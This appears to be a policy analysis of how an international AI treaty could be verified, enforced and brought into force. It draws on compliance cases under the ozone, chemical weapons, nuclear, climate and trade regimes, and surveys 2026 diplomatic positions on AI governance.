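| Expert review: specialists check reports against other evidence | The secretariat or a panel of experts | A party that sends no report, or an incomplete one |
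| Questions: somebody asks the party to explain | The secretariat, a committee or another party | The party can stall if it has no deadline |
| Inspection: outsiders visit the site | The treaty body, sometimes at another party's request | The host, which controls the gates whatever the treaty requires |
| Finding: a body rules that the party is in breach | A committee, council or panel | Any state, if the rules require consensus |
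| Assistance: others help the party to comply | The parties and the donors | Donors who will not pay |
| Penalty: others impose a cost | The conference, the Security Council or injured states | States with a veto, or the party itself, by leaving |

### Russia and the ozone deadline

Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, a committee of ten parties reviews suspected breaches. It can recommend a solution but not impose one. The meeting of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, so no single state can block a finding.

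Russia had to stop producing CFCs, the best-known ozone-damaging chemicals, by 1996. In 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning that they might not meet their obligations, and the Implementation Committee treated the warning as a self-report. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (1995) lists Russia and Bulgaria among the committee members who attended that August. The procedure limits the harm from this conflict of interest by barring a party from helping to write recommendations about itself.

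The parties adopted UNEP's *Decision VII/18* that December over Russia's objection. They found that Russia was still in compliance but expected it to be in breach in 1996. They let it export the chemicals to certain former Soviet states, provided it prevented resale elsewhere. They also recommended international aid, but Russia had to report every year. Donors were to withhold payments if the committee had unanswered questions.

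Russia closed its CFC plants in December 2000, almost five years late, with money from the Global Environment Facility and a group of donor countries. The procedure worked because Russia needed the money and substitutes for the chemicals existed. The factories were also easier to close because they were already in decline.

### Syria and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool for investigating suspected cheating. Any party can ask the head of the OPCW for a challenge inspection of another party, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

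No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that does so may have to reveal its intelligence, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and invites a similar request in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack at Douma. An inspection would have been the lawful course, but it might not have been quick. A separate OPCW team investigating the attack took two weeks to reach the site.

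Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Chemical attacks continued, and the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify the attackers. Russia vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in November 2017. The convention's parties, none of which has a veto, then voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself.

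In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. President Assad's government never fully disclosed its chemical weapons programme, and full cooperation began only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

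The vote to expand the OPCW's powers is a useful precedent for getting around a veto, but the penalty was much too small to influence a government fighting for its survival.

### North Korea, Iran and the Security Council

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its parties from having nuclear weapons. These states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. The agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote and report it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions.

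In 1992 the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which merely called on it to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and again announced its withdrawal. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, some fourteen years after inspectors had detected the problem.

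Iran's case shows both what referral can achieve and how it can fail. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal limited Iran's programme and suspended the sanctions, but they returned in 2025 after attempts to restore the deal failed.

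On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board had "deliberated for years" before the finding, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It then put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted to do so by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026). The EU said the IAEA's Statute requires this step, but it came fifteen months after the finding.

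Russia and China voted against the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council, where they can veto any new sanctions. An analyst quoted in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) called the referral "an exercise in futility". When the Council met on 27 October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told it that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

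Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites three weeks later. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium close to weapons grade, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has since verified where it is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning.

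The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the most dangerous material. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts how Iran has also turned on the agency, accusing its head of partiality. This matters for proposals to enforce an AI treaty by force, because a government that expects an adverse finding to lead to missile strikes on its data centres has a strong reason never to let inspectors in.

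### Canada leaves Kyoto

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one of the toughest compliance procedures in environmental law. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions figures and referred problems to a compliance committee. The committee's enforcement branch had ten members, who served as individuals and could decide without any government's consent. A country that missed its target for 2008–12 had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell emissions credits in the meantime.

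This worked for problems with a country's bookkeeping. In 2008 the branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because of flaws in how it estimated its emissions, and restored its rights about seven months later, after Greece had fixed the flaws.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen instead. In December 2011 its environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion, and the government gave the required year's notice to leave. Its withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the commitment period ended, well before the protocol's enforcement branch could have ruled on whether Canada had met its target.

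The penalty was weak because it would be deducted from a country's next emissions allowance, and no country had to accept another target. Leaving was also lawful and had few consequences. Drafters of an AI convention could require longer notice and specify that leaving does not end an investigation or cancel a penalty for earlier conduct. These terms could not make a former party pay, but they would give other governments a firmer legal basis for acting against it.

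### Trade disputes and the missing judges

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the injured state enforces the rules itself. It must first consult the state it accuses, then take the case to a panel of experts. If the loser does not change its policy, arbitrators calculate the harm, and the WTO authorises the winner to raise tariffs or suspend other benefits by the same amount. Only a consensus of all members, including the winner, can block this authorisation.

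Canada and Mexico used the procedure against American rules that required shops to label meat by country of origin. In December 2015 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at about $1 billion a year. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks, before the tariffs began. The dispute had taken seven years, and the United States owed nothing for the harm in the meantime.

The same right to retaliate is worth much less to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. Arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States still did not comply.

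A bigger problem since December 2019 is that a losing state can leave a case unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges left. Members appoint the judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked every new appointment because it says the judges exceeded their powers. In 2022 a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and Indonesia appealed a few weeks later. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but others, including the United States, have not.

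The WTO's founders made rulings almost impossible to block but let any one member block the appointment of appeal judges. An AI convention could avoid this problem by letting a majority elect its judges or experts and keeping incumbents in office until their successors are elected.

### Why some responses worked

Russia and the United States changed course when others controlled aid or export markets they wanted and could restore access quickly once the two countries complied. Syria lost only voting rights, which it could do without, and Canada could avoid its penalty by leaving the treaty.

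The successes were also the easier cases, because closing old factories or repealing a labelling law is a much smaller concession for a government than giving up a nuclear programme. The ozone procedure might have failed just as badly against North Korea, so its record does not prove that committees and aid work better than sanctions.

A rule against developing a dangerous model could resemble the ozone case for a country that wants help building an AI industry, but it would be closer to the nuclear case for a government that believes its security will depend on the model.

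### The deterrence sum

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty needs to be. Let *G* be what a state gains from a breach, *p* the probability that others detect it, and *F* the penalty if they do. A state that cares only about its average gain will comply if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, or

*F* > *G* / *p*

If a breach is worth 10 units and the probability of detection is 0.2, the penalty must exceed 50 units to deter it. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 12.5. Better inspection can therefore allow much smaller penalties, which is useful because states dislike imposing large ones.

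The calculation assumes that the cheating party keeps its gain and that an accurate penalty immediately follows detection. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Penalty needed at 0.2 | Penalty needed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sum | 50 | 12.5 |
| Detection comes early enough to cancel the gain | 40 | 2.5 |
| A veto stops half of all penalties | 100 | 25 |
| The penalty comes five years late, and the state values each year 10% less than the one before | 85 | 21 |
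| An honest state has a 0.1 chance of a wrongful penalty | 100 | 14.3 |

Early detection helps most when inspectors are good at finding breaches, and errors do the most harm when inspectors are bad at it. With a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 100, an honest state would expect to lose 10 units through errors, as much as a cheating state stood to gain, so few governments would join.

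Damage to a state's reputation can lower the formal penalty required. If exposure alone led to a loss of trust worth 5 units to the state, the basic figures would fall to 45 and 7.5. But some leaders gain support at home by defying foreign inspectors, and exposure may benefit them.

The sum's most serious omission is irreversible harm, because it compares the penalty only with what the cheat gains, not with what everyone else loses. If an AI system escapes human control, or thieves copy a model that helps them make pathogens, a penalty cannot reverse the harm. The sum is a reasonable guide for late reports and skipped tests, but not for the most dangerous training, which inspectors would have to catch before it finished.

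### What inspectors could verify about AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account of how this might work. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of leading AI chips for several months. A state would declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and the verifier would then have to establish four things:

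- The declared work really took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A cheat would choose whichever of these the verifier checks worst, so the weakest check roughly determines the overall chance of detection. If three of the checks would each catch a breach with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability 0.2, the penalty would still have to be above 50 under the basic calculation.

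Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices that would record either the data passing between chips or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so one could catch what another missed. Those that rely on people could start fairly soon, but the technical ones need substantial research before they could withstand a state determined to evade them.

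| What to verify | Main evidence | State of the methods in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, a registry, location checks, visits | Visits are established; remote location checks could start within about a year |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, inspections | Good for large sites that nobody is hiding; poor for small ones |
| Training runs | Measurements of power and network traffic, logs, re-running part of the work | Working experiments, but no complete system |
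| Test results | Repeating the tests on a model whose identity the hardware confirms | Small pilots; experts still disagree about what the tests prove |
| Incidents | Reports from victims and cloud providers, whistleblowers, interviews | Usable now, but nobody knows how many incidents they would miss |

Chips are the best place to start looking for breaches. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods of enforcing American export controls. They estimate that the methods could be ready in about a year, and suggest that an international agreement could use them too. They rate site visits as highly effective but costly and intrusive. A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. They would use such remote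 checks routinely and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Visits can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had deceived inspectors on site.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because very few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers using mostly public information had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal the location. The paper concludes that finding undeclared chips is the hardest part of verification and becomes harder as developers need fewer chips for the same capability. Satellites can pick out very large data centres, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings.

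The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored computing power to the equivalent of 16 chips. This limit would be hard to enforce because nobody could see a breach that small from outside. Enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and a thorough count of chips when the treaty began.

Detection is more promising inside a known data centre. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current of a single chip and detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, though the method depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the centre used its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points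 out that such methods cover only the chips that inspectors already monitor, and finds that checking what data a developer used for training needs more research.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' records are usable now, but chips that reliably count their own operations still have to be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take between eighteen months and four years, and that the chips would need four more years to spread widely, so a programme that began today would finish between 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not new tests, but they agree with Baker and colleagues' view that the technical layers are unfinished.

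Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to resist every attack if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with the IAEA's seals and cameras.

Some existing AI chips could help inspectors confirm test results, because they can run an agreed program on secret data and release only the answer. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Even a perfectly secure test might measure the wrong thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Inspectors could therefore more easily confirm that a developer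 ran the required tests than that its model was safe.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They propose reducing these risks by exempting small projects and by giving verifiers brief results, such as pass or fail, instead of the underlying models and data.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

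Evidence about AI will often be ambiguous, as with the unexplained electricity use. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become steadily more demanding:

1. Ask the party for an explanation.
2. Investigate the site, company or staff concerned.
3. Use more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows.
4. Demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
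5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot gain from a series of doubtful acts.

An AI convention could let the secretariat ask questions and open investigations on its own initiative. For inspections, it could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council object. It should also let the secretariat start inspections, since governments have been unwilling to accuse each other. Refusing to admit inspectors could count as a breach even if nobody could prove what was inside the site.

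Demanding that a cluster be switched off is the most useful step against irreversible harm, but also the most expensive if made in error. A pause at a large data centre could cost its owner millions of dollars a day. The treaty could let a small panel of experts order a pause of a few days and require a council vote to extend it. The host government would still have to carry out the order.

Investigators also have to distinguish a company's breach from a government's. A government that reports a company's hidden training run and stops it has complied with the treaty, but one that knew about the run and said nothing should face the penalty itself.

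### Penalties that could hurt

The parties could ban a violator's AI companies from their markets. They could act within weeks, target the company responsible and lift the ban once it complied. A ban by the EU, Japan and India together could hurt American developers that earn a large share of their revenue abroad. It would also deprive customers in those countries of tools they rely on, and the United States might respond with tariffs. The treaty should specify this penalty, so that a violator that had ratified it would find it harder to object under trade law. A market ban would do little to stop a secret military project, because such a project doesn't need customers.

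Cutting off the supply of chips would affect such a project more directly. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes machines essential for producing these chips. A few governments could therefore stop most new supplies, but the violator would keep the chips it already had. Switching those off remotely would require hardware that does not yet exist, and Ansari expects many states to refuse foreigners that power.

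Like a public list, this penalty would work best against a country that imports its chips and least well against the two leading powers. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold, and Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry. Negotiators might do better to offer China more chips in return for verified compliance, so that China would have something to lose. A chip embargo against the United States is hard to imagine, since Taiwan depends on American military support.

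Parties could also withhold benefits that the treaty provides, such as computing time, access to advanced models or money for training officials. This is closest to the arrangement that worked with Russia, and it would matter most to states with small AI industries. It works only if the benefits are valuable and the violator cannot buy them elsewhere. The parties should never withhold safety information, because a state already taking risks would then take them with less knowledge.

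Baker and colleagues also list sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. They note that all of them would harm both sides and would ideally deter breaches without anyone using them. For the United States and China, the most credible threat may be that the other will stop complying too. That could deter a government that fears a race more than it hopes to win one, although carrying out the threat would defeat the treaty's purpose.

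## Getting states to agree and join

A market ban or a chip embargo can hurt a violator only if enough of the right states have joined the treaty that imposes it. By December 2026 states had not begun to negotiate such a treaty, though some governments wanted talks. The United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. China wanted the UN to lead, but in its main UN speeches that autumn it did not ask for binding limits on developers.

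### Where governments stand

AI has become a common subject of UN speeches. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in September's general debate mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most specific suggestion. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked the General Assembly on 26 September to consider every option, including a framework convention on AI safeguards. The safeguards he described were testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested a new institution that could do for AI some of what existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology. He thinks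 it is too late to halt AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

A day earlier, at the Asia Society in New York, he had asked "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and cited the treaties on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). Singapore is asking for a discussion and has not committed to a text.

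Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI in his own UN speech. Garekar treats this as a similar proposal, and it may be, but such a framework could also be a model law that each country adopts for itself.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He was closing a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the UN and Barbados hosted. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he asked states to develop the framework within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

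Nothing on that list has to be in a treaty, and a year is so short that another advisory text is more likely than a treaty. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to keep pressing governments. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that this makes the choice of his successor critical. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action is mainly an appeal for more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

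The United States has consistently opposed global governance of AI this year. In February Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said at the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

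But the administration does make international arrangements on AI when it can choose the partners and the terms. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories, including the EU, after a summit in June. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In September, the administration reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

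China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In July, shortly after China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai, its ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to consult other countries on AI governance through the UN (China Daily, 2026). On 23 September he told the Security Council that states should soon form a global governance framework with broad consensus, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. He also objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and to forcing countries to choose sides. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports a similar speech on 24 November, in which he warned against overstretching the idea of national security. These statements fit a treaty that guarantees access to technology at least as well as one that restricts frontier models.

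European governments favour more oversight but have not united behind a treaty. Finland and Norway led the Call for Control, which asks states only to explore an international institution. French President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to be able to audit the models they use, but also said France intends to take part in the race to build them. At the Geneva dialogue in July, the EU asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. It had deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes it harder for the EU to urge other states to act quickly.

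Some of the companies a convention would regulate have asked for more than their own government will accept. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, systems for verifying commitments, and common global testing standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for shared standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

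### The committee vote in November

In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft, which is not a treaty, would confirm the UN as a place where governments discuss how civilian AI can help development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Russian legal news agency RAPSI described as the draft's purpose.

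Ireland, explaining the EU's opposition, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the subject there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, and the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against.

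Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different account in a report by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, saying that support came from states that want a digital future that certain countries and corporations don't dictate. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

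Many of the Western governments that voted against the text had voted in February to appoint the panel's members. This time they objected to a particular text from a particular sponsor. The vote of 79 to 57 therefore does not measure how many states support or oppose an AI convention.

The Assembly does not count abstentions when it calculates a majority, so 79 votes out of 136 were enough. The same vote would have failed at a diplomatic conference that used the usual two-thirds rule for adopting a treaty, which would have required 91 votes. A proposal to negotiate an AI convention would need a sponsor that both groups trust. Singapore may be better placed than Russia or the United States, since it signed the Call for Control alongside European leaders and depends on trade with both China and the West.

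### Negotiating through the General Assembly

The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations over the objections of powerful states, and those negotiations can still succeed. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to adopt another Russian resolution, this one to draft a convention on cybercrime. The United States and EU countries voted against it but joined the talks to protect their interests, and five years later the Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote.

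Talks on a UN tax convention did worse at keeping the United States involved. The UN's *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* records 125 votes in the same committee in 2024 for a text on international tax cooperation. American delegates walked out of the first negotiating session in February 2025, and the other states continued without them.

Trump's speech suggests that AI talks would resemble the tax talks. The other states could still write rules, which would have the legitimacy of a forum where every country has a vote. According to Guterres, as reported by allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI. But those countries would be writing duties for developers that mostly work elsewhere.

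### What consensus does

Requiring consensus avoids that problem by giving every state a veto. One example is the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the 128 countries that have ratified it make decisions by consensus.

Guterres had asked states to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons by the end of 2026. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed, although campaigners said most countries supported work toward a treaty. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and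 the United States for blocking stronger wording.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while granting that others would see it less favorably. Her view has some merit, because the states that build these weapons are still in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave most of the danger in place. But the military powers have conceded nothing in 14 years, and the rule lets them prolong the talks without losing anything.

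A consensus rule would probably do the same to a convention on frontier AI. Opponents would seldom need to veto anything, because negotiators would remove whatever they expected an opponent to reject. Consensus works better for technical questions on which no state expects to lose much, such as a common form for reporting incidents.

### What a willing coalition gains and loses

In the 1990s the parties to the same weapons convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign one. The states that wanted a ban negotiated it outside the UN, in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign because the other states refused.

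The result was a clear ban that allowed no reservations. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that did not join. For about two decades the United States hardly used these mines and did not export them, though it had begun to restrict exports before the treaty existed.

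The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty and kept large stockpiles of mines. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had accepted the ban when an attack seemed unlikely, but withdrew once a neighbour outside the treaty became a threat.

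An AI coalition would start from a weaker position than a coalition against landmines. A country that clears its minefields makes its people safer whatever other countries do, but a country with no frontier developers gains little by banning frontier training. Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN panel's report, put the United States at roughly 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A coalition without either country could cover at most about 10% of that computing power.

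Such a coalition should therefore concentrate on rules that by themselves protect its members. It could require test results before a model goes on sale in any member's market, share incident reports, and pay for a common team of testers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested another rule in Bridgetown, that the terms of sale should let any country that buys access to a model cut it off in an emergency. A single small market could not make a company accept that, but thirty countries buying together might.

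### Starting with two powers

The United States and China could instead agree first and invite others later. Together they have about 90% of the computing power, so a treaty between them would cover far more frontier development than one among all the other states.

The best precedent is the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks in Moscow. It entered into force that October, after the three had ratified it, and more than 100 other states soon signed. The three governments had already been discussing a test ban for years, though, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. They went on testing underground for decades. France and China refused to join and continued to test in the atmosphere.

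An AI equivalent would begin with rules that each power could check from outside or had little wish to break. Amodei's example, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, is of the second kind because almost every state has already renounced such weapons. The new duty would mainly be to make companies prevent their models from helping anyone build them. The deal on incidents may be a start, but sharing information after something goes wrong concedes much less than limiting what a laboratory may train.

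China would find an exclusive club awkward to defend because it has objected to "small circles", and other governments would resent having no say. Balakrishnan argues that a durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake. The 1963 treaty partly did this by being open to every state from the start, but later members had to accept a text that three governments had written.

### Widening the treaty that exists

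States could also join the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has not yet entered into force. Its text is already drafted, and the organisation's older convention on cybercrime grew over more than twenty years from a mostly European treaty into one with about 80 parties. However, outsiders need the consent of every existing party to join, and the AI convention's exemptions for research and defence would leave the most dangerous work outside its main duties unless the parties added a protocol. Joining could plausibly improve protection against harmful decisions by public agencies, but it would save little time for frontier models.

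The table compares what each route could deliver. The shares are upper limits, which assume that every state available for that route joins.

| Route | Largest share of AI computing power | What it could realistically produce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, without the United States | 25% | General duties, institutions and help for poorer states | Rules for companies that no party controls |
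| Consensus forum | 100% | Definitions and reporting forms | Years of talks under a veto |
| Coalition without the United States and China | 10% | Conditions for selling AI in members' markets, shared testing | Developers ignore it, or members leave under pressure |
| United States and China first | 90% | Narrow limits that each can check | Either stops complying, or others refuse to join |
| Council of Europe convention | Depends on whether the United States ratifies | Protection of people's rights | Few ratifications, and exemptions for the riskiest work |

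Governments can use more than one route at once. A coalition could agree on tests and market rules now, in wording that a later treaty between the United States and China could adopt. Each group might instead defend its own text, however, and Tanner and colleagues suggest this may already be happening between American and Chinese initiatives.

### How many states must ratify

Negotiators have to decide how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force. A low number lets it take effect quickly. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any states, and reached that number within ten months of opening for signature. But with a low number, the first parties take on the treaty's burdens before they know whether the important states will join.

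The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the opposite danger. It lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors during the negotiations, and all 44 must ratify it before it can take effect. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but that total excludes nine on the list: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, any one of the nine can still legally keep it out of force.

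The treaty has still had some effect. A preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a weapon. But no state can yet demand an inspection on another's territory, because that right begins only when the treaty enters into force. An AI convention with a similar list would risk leaving its inspectors without the power to inspect.

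The Paris Agreement was to take effect once at least 55 states, accounting for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. Under the official figures, China accounted for about 20% of emissions and the United States for about 18%. Even if both had refused, the remaining 62% would have been enough, so no single state had a veto. The agreement met both conditions less than ten months after it was adopted.

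The same percentage has a very different effect on AI. A state can block a share rule by itself if all the other states' shares add up to less than the threshold. The United States could block a 55% rule alone because the others have 25%, but China could not because the others would still have 85%. The United States could also meet the 55% condition by itself, so the remaining 54 states would only need to sign.

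| Required share of AI computing power | Who could block it alone | How the parties could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody | China alone, or every state except the two powers |
| 25% | Nobody | The United States alone, or every other state together |
| 55% | The United States | The United States alone |
| 80% | The United States | The United States, with China or half of everyone else's share |
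| 90% | The United States and China | Both together |

China gains a veto only if the threshold exceeds 85%. Negotiators who want to require both China and the United States to join before the treaty takes effect could name them in the text, which would be simpler and more honest than choosing a number with the same result. If they want the treaty to be able to take effect without the United States, they cannot set the threshold above 25%.

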